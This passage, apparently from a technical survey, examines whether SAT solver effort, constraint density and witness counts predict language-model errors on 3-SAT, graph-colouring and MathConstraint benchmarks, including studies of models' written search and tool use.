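A shorter argument is to add up the number of true edges at each of the three corners. Every edge has two ends, so this counts each true edge twice and the total is even. But the charges require three odd counts, whose sum is odd. The same argument applies to every connected graph. *Characterizing Tseitin-formulas with short regular resolution refutations* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2021) explains that the formula has a witness exactly when the charges add up to an even number. Changing the charge at one corner of the triangle to 0 gives the formula two witnesses.

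### Long proofs on expanders, short ones on ladders

A solver limited to resolution can't use the shortcut directly, because it has to express everything in clauses. A parity constraint on k variables takes 2^(k−1) clauses, which is four for three variables and more than 500 million for 30.

On a ladder, which has two rails joined by rungs, the constraints stay small. Adding the constraints of the two corner vertices at one end cancels the rung between them, which appears in both, and leaves a constraint on the first two rail edges. Adding the constraints of the next two vertices, one at a time, cancels those edges and the next rung, and leaves a constraint on the next two rail edges. The running constraint never involves more than three edges, so each rung takes a fixed number of resolution steps. At the far end no edges remain, and the constraint requires zero to be odd.

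An expander is a graph with few edges at each vertex in which every group of vertices, up to half the total, has many edges leading out of it. Adding the constraints together in any order eventually produces a constraint with many edges. A resolution proof doesn't have to add whole constraints, so this is only the intuition, but Urquhart proved in 1987 that resolution proofs for these constraints must still be long. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) gives the lower bound on their length as 2 to the power of a constant times the number of vertices.

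Proof length depends on the graph's treewidth, a number that measures how far the graph is from being a tree. Trees have treewidth 1 and ladders 2, while the treewidth of an expander grows in proportion to its number of vertices. De Colnet and Mengel studied regular resolution, a restricted form of resolution that corresponds to DPLL-style search. They proved that, for graphs with a bounded number of edges per vertex, proof length stays polynomial exactly when treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of vertices.

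As with XORSAT, this difficulty depends on the method. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (Chew, de Colnet and colleagues, 2024) studies formulas that require the number of true variables in a list to be both even and odd. The contradiction is obvious when stated in words. When it is written as clauses, it has a short resolution proof if both halves take the variables in the same order, but almost every random reordering of one half makes the shortest proof exponentially long. In earlier experiments, CDCL solvers ran out of time at about 50 variables. Solvers of other designs do better. The one in *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) can handle Urquhart's expander formulas, and its proofs may introduce new variables, such as one for the parity of two others.

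A language model that noticed the parity shortcut would therefore find expanders no harder than ladders.

### An accuracy test at nearly equal density

Verma used expanders and ladders to separate density from solver effort. His expander formulas came from random graphs with three edges at every vertex, which are very likely to be expanders, and had a density of 2.67. The ladder formulas had nearly the same density, and no clause in either family had more than three literals. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose met 51 times as many contradictions on the expanders as on the ladders, on average. Five other CDCL solvers also met more contradictions on the expanders, with ratios from 32 to 227.

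Each model then judged 243 formulas: 60 expanders, 60 ladders, the 120 random formulas reported earlier, and three pigeonhole formulas. The table shows accuracy on the three large unsatisfiable families, with the hardest for Glucose at the top.

| Family | Median conflict count at about 24 variables | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
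| Ladder | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, density about 6 | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |

Accuracy rises from top to bottom in none of the columns, though it would in all of them if solver effort predicted errors. Llama 3.3 scored 20 points higher on ladders than on expanders (p = .015) and Mistral Large 3 scored 17 points higher (p = .06), but Llama 4 scored 32 points lower (p < .001).

Pooled across models, accuracy was 1.7 points higher on ladders (64 of 180 verdicts correct) than on expanders (61 of 180), with p = .74. At least two of the models responded differently to the two kinds of graph, and the pooled gap is small only because the models' gaps point in opposite directions.

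Verma also correlated correct verdicts with the logarithm of the conflict count across all the unsatisfiable formulas. The assumption predicts a negative correlation, but the pooled value was +0.15, and the values for the three models ranged from +0.03 to +0.28. The random formulas probably account for much of this, since they are the easiest for Glucose and the models mostly got them wrong.

### How much the experiment can show

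The factor of 51 comes from formulas larger than any the models were tested on. The test covered 12 to 30 variables, but its expanders and ladders stopped at about 24. At that size, Glucose's averages differ by a factor of only about 3.5. Verma kept the formulas small because accuracy approaches its floor on larger ones.

Even a factor of 3.5 should affect a model that writes out a solver's search. In the calculation at the start of this section, 33 and 113 contradictions led to success rates 28 points apart. But Llama 3.3's answers had a median length of about 555 tokens, far too short to work through a hundred contradictions. None of the three models is a reasoning model, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that do search at length. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, gave no verdict on 189 of the 243 formulas, and Verma excluded it from the main results. Including it changes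 the pooled gap only to +2.5 points.

The models answered only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", without giving a satisfying assignment or a proof. Every expander and ladder formula was unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is the rate at which it answered "unsatisfiable". Anything in the text that prompts this answer could create an accuracy gap between the two families, and their formulas look slightly different. With 12 vertices, an expander formula has 18 variables and 48 clauses, all with three literals, while the ladder formula has 16 variables and 40 clauses, eight of which have only two literals. Llama 3.3's accuracy dropped sharply on relabelled pigeonhole formulas, which shows that surface differences can matter a lot.

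A simple control would be to change the charge of one vertex in an unsatisfiable Tseitin formula, which makes the formula satisfiable but keeps its graph and number of clauses. If a model answers "unsatisfiable" equally often for both versions, its accuracy on the original is not evidence that it can find the contradiction.

The samples are also small, with 60 formulas in each family, so the gap for a single model has a standard error of eight or nine points. The experiment still shows that a builder can't assume solver effort predicts model errors.

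### Evidence for a link

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on logic grid puzzles. The models had to work out from a list of clues who lives in which house and what each person drinks, owns or does. Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles with two to six houses and two to six attributes, each with exactly one solution. They ran the solver Z3 on every puzzle 32 times and averaged its conflict counts.

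Accuracy fell steeply as conflicts increased, and most models struggled above 20 conflicts. OpenAI's o1, the best model, solved 97.2% of the puzzles with the smallest search spaces and 42.5% of those with the largest. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell from 81.3% to zero between the same two groups. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model filled in the whole grid correctly, so a bias towards one verdict can't explain these results.

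Puzzle size can explain why accuracy falls as conflicts rise. Larger grids cause more conflicts, but they also have more cells to fill. A model that got each cell right 97% of the time, independently, would solve 89% of grids with two houses and two attributes, but only 33% of grids with six of each. Lin and colleagues did not hold size constant when they plotted accuracy against conflicts, but their data would allow it, since they generated 40 puzzles of every size.

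Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, kept the number of clauses the same across several families of Tseitin formulas, and models still did much worse on some families than on others. They conclude that clause and variable counts do not fully explain how models perform. This fits Verma's data, in which the type of graph also affected accuracy. But Verma points out that the number of variables, text length and clause length all varied between their families. They compared whole families and left testing whether solver effort predicts errors on individual formulas to future work.

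*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on generated combinatorial problems of 39 types, such as scheduling and finding large cliques in graphs, and recorded how long a solver took on each problem. From the easy set to the hard set, median solver time rose from 0.20 to 2.52 seconds and the leading models' mean accuracy fell from 80.5% to 42.0%. Within the hard set, though, the logarithm of solver time had a correlation of only −0.15 with accuracy, accounting for about 2% of the variation.

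Pati and colleagues admitted a problem to the hard set only if at least one leading model had failed it, which affects both findings. This selection lowers accuracy on the hard set regardless of solver time, and it could weaken the correlation by removing problems that every model solved.

| Study | Held constant | Free to vary | Link between solver effort and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Satisfiability, maximum clause length and, nearly, density | Graph structure, a few short clauses | No consistent direction |
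| Jiang and Cai | Number of clauses | Number of variables, text length, clause length | Families differ, individual formulas untested |
| Lin and colleagues | Type of puzzle, exactly one solution | Size of the grid | Strong, but size could explain it |
| Pati and colleagues | Prompt format, admission rule | Type and size of problem | Weak within the hard set |

### Do thresholds predict what people find hard?

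*SATURN* (2025), which uses SAT problems to train language models, rejects the threshold as a guide to difficulty. It argues that people and language models work by trial, checking and reasoning, and that solver-like transitions hardly appear in this kind of thinking. There is evidence against this claim for people.

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave people knapsack problems, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. People did worse on problems that were harder by a computer scientist's measure. One such measure is Sahni-k, which *Not so smart?* describes. It is the number of items someone has to put in the knapsack before a greedy method, which always adds the item with the most value per unit of weight, can finish correctly.

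Suppose the limit is 10 kg and there are three items: 5 kg worth $10, 3 kg worth $5, and 5 kg worth $8. The greedy method takes the first two, worth $15, and has no room for the third. The best choice is the two 5 kg items, worth $18. If the $8 item is already in the knapsack, the greedy method adds the $10 item and reaches $18, so Sahni-k is 1.

This measure assumes that people use something like a particular algorithm, but nobody knows which algorithm they use, if any. Murawski (2026) says in *Carsten Murawski's research overview* that this is why his group turned to closeness to the threshold. This closeness predicted both how long people spent on a knapsack problem and whether they solved it. A later study led by Pablo Franco and Karlo Doroc found similar patterns for 3-SAT and the travelling salesperson problem.

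In the 3-SAT experiment, people judged formulas with five variables and had up to 110 seconds for each. They were right 87% of the time, but less often near the threshold, the density at which half the formulas are satisfiable. The number of clauses had no significant effect on accuracy once the analysis accounted for closeness to the threshold. In all three problems, people did better when there were more solutions.

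The dip near the threshold has the same weakness as evidence about people as it has about models, because someone who guessed from density would also do worst there. The knapsack and routing results are more convincing. The researchers also measured how close each problem was to the borderline between "yes" and "no", which for routing was the gap between the permitted route length and the shortest possible one. This measure explained 47% of the variation in accuracy between knapsack problems and 74% between routing problems, but only 17% between 3-SAT formulas. Even that 17% may partly reflect whether a formula was satisfiable, since the measure is zero for every satisfiable formula.

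Murawski calls the relation between these properties and human performance universal, which seems too strong a claim to base on three types of small problem. A test builder also can't assume that the relation holds for language models. For example, people did worse on satisfiable 3-SAT formulas than on unsatisfiable ones, whereas many models do worse on the unsatisfiable ones.

### Difficulty measures a test builder can defend

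The number of variables and clauses is the easiest measure to defend, because tests have repeatedly found that accuracy falls as problems grow. At around 30 clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy on Wei and colleagues' story puzzles approached the 50% expected from guessing. But Es-sebbani and colleagues' tests with filler clauses showed that size reflects how much a model has to read and keep track of as well as how much it has to search.

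For satisfiable formulas, the number of witnesses is a good additional measure of difficulty, and the builder should count them for each formula. The count doesn't depend on any solver, and having more witnesses helped people and most of the models that Hazra and colleagues tested, though not the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. *SATURN* estimates difficulty from the expected size of the solution space. For random 3-SAT, the expected share of assignments that are witnesses depends only on the number of clauses, so this estimate can't distinguish between two formulas of the same size when one has few witnesses and the other has many.

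Density is useful for choosing a mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, but it can't rank the difficulty of formulas generated at the same density. A conflict count can, though only for the solver that produced it. A benchmark builder who reports conflict counts should name the solver and call the result solver difficulty.

The error rates of a panel of models directly measure how hard a problem is for language models. They go out of date as models improve, and they are circular if the benchmark's builder uses the same models to select the problems and report the scores.

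A benchmark builder can run a small experiment to test whether a solver's conflict count is a good measure of difficulty for a language model. The builder would generate several hundred satisfiable formulas with 20 variables and 92 clauses, record each one's conflict count and number of satisfying assignments, and require models to supply a satisfying assignment. Because all the formulas are satisfiable and have the same size and density, those properties can't explain any relation between either count and the models' errors. For a second set, containing only unsatisfiable formulas, models would have to supply checkable proofs instead.

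## What do difficulty profiles show about how a model searches?

Different search methods fail on different formulas, so the pattern of a model's errors is evidence about its method. A model that never revises a choice should start failing as soon as satisfying assignments become scarce. One that can backtrack should start failing only when they are scarcer still. One that judges satisfiability by the number of clauses should do equally well whether a formula of a given size has one satisfying assignment or a hundred.

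The table lists the results that five methods should produce on random 3-SAT. These predictions are for a model that must supply a witness for a satisfiable formula and that answers "no solution" if it finds none. The last row covers only verdicts, because guessing from density produces no witnesses.

| Method | As density rises | More witnesses at the same density | Where the errors fall |
|---|---|---|---|
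| Full backtracking | Always right, with the longest working near the threshold | Same accuracy, shorter working | Nowhere |
| Backtracking with a step limit | Accuracy dips near the threshold | Accuracy rises | Satisfiable formulas |
| Greedy assignment without revision | Accuracy starts falling at low density and recovers above the threshold | Accuracy rises steeply | Satisfiable formulas |
| Local search with a step limit | Accuracy dips near the threshold | Accuracy rises | Satisfiable formulas |
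| Guessing from density | Near 100% at both ends, 50% in the middle | No change | Unsatisfiable formulas below the cutoff, satisfiable ones above it |

The three middle rows are nearly the same. The methods differ in where the dip begins, but algorithmic thresholds locate that point only for very large formulas. Even blind guessing does better when there are more witnesses. A formula with ten variables has 1,024 possible assignments, so 100 independent guesses have a 9% chance of finding a witness if only one exists and a 63% chance if there are ten.

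The profile also depends on what a model does when it runs out of steps. If it gives no answer instead of answering "no solution", most of its errors will be on unsatisfiable formulas, which take longest to search. Accuracy can therefore rule out some search methods but will rarely identify the one a model uses.

### Accuracy and the number of witnesses

Hazra and colleagues plotted accuracy on satisfiable formulas against the satisfiability ratio, the share of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Accuracy rose with this ratio both inside and outside the hard region for every model except DeepSeek R1. They say R1's steady accuracy resembles that of a classical solver.

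For the four models that improved, the ratio partly reflects formula length. A formula with a single satisfying assignment has a ratio of 12.5% if it has three variables and 0.1% if it has ten. Random formulas have an average ratio of about 26% with 10 clauses and 0.3% with 43. Formulas with low ratios therefore tend to be the longest in the pool, and a model that loses track of long lists would show the same rising curve as one that searches greedily.

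R1's flat curve is more informative, because R1 didn't do much worse when satisfying assignments were scarce or formulas were longer. This rules out greedy assignment and a small number of blind guesses. It doesn't show that R1 was backtracking, since a long enough local search would also find nearly every satisfying assignment among 1,024 candidates. The formulas were also too small to test deep search. Cocco and Monasson's estimate for DPLL, extended down to ten variables, gives about four branching decisions for an unsatisfiable formula near the threshold.

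### What R1 and GPT-4o wrote

Hazra and colleagues also read the models' working and matched it by eye to known algorithms. In one example, R1 and GPT-4o both wrongly concluded that a satisfiable ten-variable formula had no solution, but they reached that conclusion in different ways.

GPT-4o assigned variables greedily, going down the list of clauses and setting a variable whenever a clause was not yet satisfied. It made variable 10 true for the first clause, 7 true for the second and 3 true for the third. At the eighteenth clause, all three literals were already false, and GPT-4o declared the formula unsatisfiable without reconsidering any of its choices. This greedy approach fits GPT-4o's accuracy profile.

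R1 first looked for clauses with a single literal and for variables that appear only plain or only negated. It found neither, so it counted how often each variable occurred and started with a frequent one. Before setting variable 6 to true, it checked which clauses that would satisfy. It then propagated the consequences and found that variable 1 had to be both true and false. R1 traced the conflict to its choice for variable 6 and tried the other value. Hazra and colleagues found that R1 often jumped back over several choices to the one that had caused the conflict, as CDCL solvers do.

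R1 also made mistakes that a solver would not make:

- After backtracking had unset variable 3, it went on using the old value.
- It derived a value for variable 5 from a clause that was already satisfied.
- In some cases it overlooked a clause, for example by considering only 47 of 48.
- It stopped with part of the search tree unexplored, writing that "every path I try leads to a contradiction".

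The first of these is a failure of bookkeeping. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) describes a system in which a separate program stores the state of the search. The neural network only has to signal whether to branch or backtrack, and its backtrack signal is the same whether the program goes back one level or several. R1 had no such program and had to reconstruct the current assignment from its own text.

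Early stopping seems inconsistent with R1's flat curve, because a model that abandons its search too soon should fail to find a witness more often when fewer exist. Perhaps R1 rarely stopped early on formulas this small, or its other mistakes were common enough to hide the effect. We can't tell from a few annotated examples, which Hazra and colleagues selected to illustrate failures.

The length of R1's working is further evidence of search. R1 wrote more in the harder regions and on longer problems, while the other models' output stayed roughly constant. But denser formulas have more clauses to discuss, so extra length near the threshold suggests search only if the working gets shorter again at high density.

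R1 searched less systematically on the menu version of the problem. It still backtracked and corrected itself, but it had trouble turning the diners' preferences into clauses, and some of its working looked more like local search. The same model can therefore use different methods on the same formula, depending on the wording.

### A colouring result that reversed

Heyman and Zylberberg tried to measure the need for search directly. Their greedy score is the success rate of the simple program they used to sort colourable graphs. It never revises a colour:

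1. Pick an uncoloured vertex at random.
2. Give it the first colour on a fixed list that none of its neighbours has. If its neighbours already use every colour, stop and count a failure.
3. Move to a random uncoloured neighbour and repeat step 2. If there is none, return to step 1.

Five vertices are in a row, each joined to the next, and each can be red or green. The program might start by colouring the second vertex red and then the first green. If it next picks the fifth vertex, it colours that red and the fourth green. The third vertex then has one red and one green neighbour, so the program fails. It can fail only through this sequence or its mirror image, which together have a probability of 1/15. The greedy score is therefore 14/15, or about 0.93.

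Problems with a low score should be hard for a model that can't revise its choices. On graphs with eight vertices and four colours, all four standard models failed on more than 60% of the colourable problems with scores below 0.9. The two reasoning models did much better, but their error rates were sharply higher on problems with scores below 0.5. In the abstract version of the problem, o1-mini's error rate was about 4.5% for scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and about 16% for lower scores, while R1's was about 3% and 10.5%. Heyman and Zylberberg concluded that reasoning models had improved less at exploring possibilities than at step-by-step reasoning.

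Heyman and Zylberberg withdrew this explanation a few months later in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025). They pointed out that graphs with more edges tend to have lower greedy scores and also lead to more errors. They therefore generated new eight-vertex graphs with exactly 19 or 20 edges and tested o1-mini and R1 five times on each of 711 colourable ones. With the number of edges fixed, error rates tended to be lower on graphs with lower greedy scores. The original relation had reversed, and the researchers do not know why.

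### Edges that were not there

Most of the reasoning models' errors on the eight-vertex problems were claims that a colourable graph was impossible to colour. When Heyman and Zylberberg read the models' reasoning, they found that it often cited edges that the prompt had not listed. Invented edges that would have made the answer correct appeared in 33 of R1's 39 wrong "impossible" answers in the abstract version, and in 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 in the version about friends' shirts. They appeared in only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at low effort in the abstract version, so that model must have had other problems as well.

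When vertices were numbered from 0 to 7, models most often invented an edge between 6 and 7. In the shirt version, they most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two people on the list.

This let the researchers run a test that did not rely on the models' working. They generated colourable graphs with 20 to 23 edges, then a second set with the same edge counts in which vertices 6 and 7 were not joined, but joining them would make the graph uncolourable. Error rates were higher on the second set for almost all models and both wordings.

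This is good evidence that the invented edges cause errors, but the graphs in the second set may also be harder to search. If joining vertices 6 and 7 makes a graph uncolourable, they must have the same colour in every valid colouring. Graphs with few colourings have more pairs like this, so the selection probably favours such graphs. Renumbering the vertices would remove this problem. The graph would keep the same colourings and greedy score, but the critical pair could become 0 and 1, which models seldom join by mistake. If errors then fell, search difficulty could not be the reason.

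*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) had already reported invented edges. In its experiment, GPT-4 checked and revised its own colourings of 100 graphs. It produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 graphs, but did not recognise any of these colourings as correct. In 39 cases it cited conflicts between vertices that were not joined or not the same colour.

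A sequence of improving answers can look like local search when the model is only making new guesses. In the same experiment, GPT-4's success rate rose from 16% to nearly 40% when a program checked the colourings instead. But telling the model only that its answer was wrong worked about as well as listing all the errors, and so did 15 separate attempts with no feedback.

### How a misreading imitates a search failure

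Suppose a model searches a 3-SAT formula perfectly but mistakenly adds one random clause. If the formula has a single witness (satisfying assignment), that witness violates the extra clause 12.5% of the time, and the model wrongly answers "no solution". If there are two witnesses that differ on about half the variables, the model makes this error only when both violate the clause, which happens about 1.6% of the time. The model's accuracy therefore rises with the number of witnesses, as it would if the model were running out of search steps.

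The same mistake also creates a dip near the threshold, where satisfiable formulas have only a few witnesses left and an extra clause can remove them all. At lower density, formulas have so many witnesses that an extra clause almost never does this. At higher density, most formulas are already unsatisfiable, and adding a clause can't change that.

Overlooking a clause has the opposite effect. An unsatisfiable formula may become satisfiable without that clause, and the model will then propose an assignment that violates it. On satisfiable formulas, the model may also choose an assignment that fails only on the overlooked clause. The direction of a model's errors is thus a clue to their cause, but not a decisive one, because a wrong "no solution" can come from an invented constraint or from giving up early, and a wrong "satisfiable" can come from an overlooked clause or from a habit of answering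 that way.

### A transformer can run the search

Generating text one token at a time does not prevent a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, from searching systematically, though some researchers have argued that it does. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* by showing how to build, for any chosen limits on the number of variables, p, and the number of clauses, a transformer that decides every 3-SAT formula within those limits. It writes out a DPLL search, with guesses, deductions and backtracking, and never needs more than p·2^(p+1) tokens.

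In the main step, the network checks all clauses in parallel. It can do this with an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text. The network represents each clause as a list of zeros and ones that marks its literals, and a second list marks the literals that are not yet false. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the number of literals in the clause that could still be true. If this number is zero, the search has reached a contradiction. If it is one, that literal must be true. For example, if A and B are true and C is unset, ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C gives one, so C must be true.

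Pan and colleagues built such a network for up to 20 variables, calculating its weights instead of training them. It judged every formula correctly in 51 test sets of 2,000 formulas each, with densities from 4.1 to 4.4. In a third of the sets, the satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differed by one literal. For p variables, the network's working never exceeded 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens. That is about 485 tokens for 20 variables, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 42 million.

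They then trained small transformers on 500,000 examples of this kind of working. The models gave the right verdict more than 99% of the time on formulas within the range of sizes used in training. Their accuracy fell drastically on formulas with more variables, so they had not learned a method that works at every size. The construction has a similar limit, because a larger formula requires a larger network.

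A program also checked whether every step in the trained models' working was valid. In the worst case, 99.8% of the verdicts were right but only 86.1% of the workings were free of errors, so in nearly 14% of cases the model reached the right verdict despite at least one invalid step.

The proof shows that a transformer can search in this way, not that any commercial model does. The network in the proof checks every clause each time it writes a token, but none of that checking appears in the text, so the length of a model's written reasoning may be a poor measure of its effort.

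### Can the written working be trusted?

Models' own counts of their search steps are not a reliable measure of how much they searched. In their density sweep with 75 variables, Zhang and colleagues prompted each model for the number of branching decisions and conflicts in its search. For most models, the counts stayed low or fluctuated, with no peak near the threshold like MiniSat's. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's counts rose markedly, but the share of formulas it judged satisfiable did not follow the true share. The researchers excluded the models' counts from their conclusions because they did not match the solver's.

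The models may have searched despite this mismatch, either by a different method from MiniSat's or while losing count. The prompt told them to print only the verdict, the two counts and any witness, so there was no written search to compare with the counts. A better test would have models show their working and use a program to count the branches in it.

A model can name a technique without using it. *Learning How to Cube* (2026) examined 388 short pieces of reasoning from a small Qwen model trained to choose which variable a solver should split on. A second language model sorted them by the technique they mentioned, and 73.5% mentioned counting how often variables occur. A program could easily check such a claim by counting the occurrences and comparing the result with the variable the model chose.

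Backtracking language doesn't guarantee a successful search either. Sourav and Balwani compared wrong and right answers to the same satisfiable formulas. About 4% of the sentences in Llama3-8B's wrong answers described backtracking, compared with 2% in Qwen3-14B's right answers and 1% in Llama3-70B's. The wrong answers mentioned about as many of the clauses as Qwen's right ones. They were about half as long as Qwen's but longer on average than Llama3-70B's right answers, so length reflects a model's style more than its success. The more consistent sign of failure was that the model kept repeating the same kinds of step.

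Sourav and Balwani also summarise earlier evidence that written reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer, or justify a conclusion the model reached another way. How much a model relies on its written steps varies with the task and the model's size.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, measured this reliance in a board game. Players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers used a language model to turn the players' written reasoning into trees of moves and replies. They then tried to predict the chosen move in two ways, using either the whole tree or only the position right after each candidate move. The second, short-sighted method predicted better for every model they analysed. When only one method was right, it was the short-sighted one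 in 1,236 cases and the whole-tree one in 512.

Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns, whereas removing the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2%. The written reasoning therefore affected the choice. But once they restored the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in only 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Also restoring the deeper analysis made almost no difference.

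These models wrote out deep searches and mostly ignored the results. Whether they do the same on 3-SAT is unknown. A solver backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, which may be several steps down, so a model that ignored its deeper steps should fail on formulas that need a deep search. R1's success on formulas with ten variables is little evidence that it uses its deeper steps, because formulas that small need few decisions.

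### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A test builder can start by fixing the number of witnesses. Formulas with 20 variables and exactly ten witnesses are easy to find at 80, 92 and 104 clauses. If accuracy falls across these as clauses are added, a shortage of witnesses can't be the reason. The builder can also keep 92 clauses and vary the number of witnesses, so that formula length can't explain a change in accuracy. If accuracy then rises with the number of witnesses, the model could still be running out of steps or inventing clauses, since both produce that rise.

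Clause length offers another way to separate the amount of text from the number of witnesses. *SATURN* notes that formulas with longer clauses differ from 3-SAT in both respects, even though they can be translated into it. The table compares formulas with 20 variables:

| Formula | Literals to read | Expected witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 92 clauses of three literals | 276 | about 5 |
| 190 clauses of four literals | 760 | about 5 |
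| 69 clauses of four literals | 276 | about 12,200 |

A model limited by reading should do about equally well on the first and third kinds of formula and worse on the second, while a model limited by the scarcity of witnesses should do much better on the third. A backtracking model might also find the second kind harder because longer clauses make unit propagation less effective. Recording a solver's conflict count for each formula would show how large this effect is.

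Telling invented clauses from an unfinished search requires checking the model's working. A program can compare every clause the model cites with the original list, track which variables are set, and test each deduction. It can then record whether the first error was an invented clause, an overlooked clause, a lost variable value or an unexplored branch. The model has a search problem if it repeatedly gives up after valid steps with branches still open, and a reading problem if it completes a valid search of the wrong formula.

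The model may still not have used the steps it wrote. To check, a tester could delete the passage in which the model derives a contradiction and let it continue from there. If the model returns to the failed branch, the passage was guiding the search. If it continues as before, it may have ignored the passage or derived the contradiction again without writing it down. Replacing the passage with a false contradiction would help distinguish these last two cases, because a model that had checked the branch itself should reject the false one.

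## Do the tests stay hard for models that improve or can run a solver?

Current 3-SAT tests are trivial for a model that can run a solver. Most published tests of language models use formulas with 3 to 75 variables, and the largest in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had 140. In Mu and Hoos's experiments, the solver kcnfs took a median of 0.04 seconds on threshold formulas with 200 variables. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), which trains small neural networks to solve such formulas directly, uses 200 to 300 variables for its hard 3-SAT problems.

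A model with a solver only has to give it the formula. If the formula is already in DIMACS, the model can copy it. If the problem is written as a story, the model has to translate it, which GPT-4 Turbo did almost perfectly with Hazra and colleagues' menus. Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* that translation tests measure how well a model can formalise a problem, not whether it can carry out the search itself.

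### MathConstraint with and without tools

Pati and colleagues tested models both ways. Their benchmark, MathConstraint, has 39 types of problem, including Latin squares, tournament schedules and graph colouring. A program picks the parameters, has a solver find the answer within an hour and writes the problem in words. The easy set has 266 problems covering 25 types, and the hard set has 329 covering all 39. To check a proposed solution, the program adds the model's values to the original constraints and runs the solver again, so any valid solution counts. If a problem has no solution, the model only has to say so.

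Twelve models tried each problem once without tools and once with a Python sandbox that included several solvers. With tools, they had up to eight rounds, and no call could run for more than 60 seconds. The table shows eight of the models:

| Model | Easy, no tools | Easy, tools | Hard, no tools | Hard, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 91.7% | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 90.2% | 42.6% | 77.5% |
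| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 91.4% | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 89.8% | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0% | 87.2% | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.6% | 89.5% | 24.9% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.7% | 71.8% | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.9% | 27.8% | 8.5% | 31.9% |

On the hard set, tools raised the average of the first six models by 28 points, and the average of all twelve by about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, 52 points, but it ran without extended thinking, so it did little working before answering when it scored 18.5% without tools. Pati and colleagues conclude that tools can partly replace extended thinking.

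Some of the gain from tools also comes from staying within the output limit. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.7 failed 189 of the hard problems, 128 of them because its answer ran too long. With tools, only four answers ran too long. The nominal cap was 16,384 tokens, but it can't have applied equally to every model, since Qwen3.6-Plus averaged about 52,000 tokens.

Tools did not help every model. With them, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 11 points on the easy set. On the hard set, its overlong answers fell from 135 to 11, but it solved only six more problems. It ran out of rounds on 57 problems, and wrong verdicts, unreadable answers and other failures also became more common.

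Even GPT-5.5 fell well short of 100% with a solver available. It gave the right verdict on 94.2% of the hard problems, but 44 of its solutions were invalid. A few problems probably took too long to solve in the sandbox, since about 1% of the hard set took the reference solver more than 653 seconds. The models also often ran plain brute-force loops instead of using the solvers. These loops made up nearly half of GPT-5.5's Python calls and 60% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

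### Right verdicts without solutions

Without tools, models were much better at saying whether a solution existed than at producing one. On the hard set, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict 79.0% of the time, 12 points above its score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right verdict 72.0% of the time but scored only 18.5%. Pati and colleagues call this difference the witness gap and conclude that deciding whether a solution exists is easier than constructing one.

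These verdicts are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. Of the hard problems, 69.3% are satisfiable, so a model that always answered "satisfiable" would get almost as many verdicts right as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Sonnet was right on about 96% of the satisfiable problems but only 17% of the unsatisfiable ones, so it seems to have answered "satisfiable" largely by default.

The type of problem also often predicts whether it has a solution. All 21 graph-labelling problems in the hard set have solutions, while 21 of the 22 problems about independent sets (groups of points with no two joined) have none. Always guessing the more common answer for each type would be right 83% of the time, which is better than GPT-5.5. The models weren't told which answer was more common for each type, but a model trained on the published set could learn this.

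A model could score 30.7% on the hard set by always answering "no solution". That is more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Llama 3.3 scored without tools. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 39.5%, and about 96 of its 130 correct answers were "no solution".

Grok 4.20's second place depends on the same kind of credit. It was right on 93% of the unsatisfiable problems, but it also labeled at least 94 of the 228 satisfiable ones unsatisfiable, so its "no solution" answers were right only about half the time. On the satisfiable problems alone, it ranks behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

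### Fewer rounds of tool use

To see how much the eight rounds mattered, Pati and colleagues went back to the recorded runs and counted only the correct answers that had arrived within a smaller number of rounds:

| Model | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5% | 41.0% | 63.2% | 80.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3% | 30.4% | 59.3% | 77.5% | 42.6% |
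| Grok 4.20 | 7.9% | 28.0% | 45.3% | 66.6% | 58.1% |
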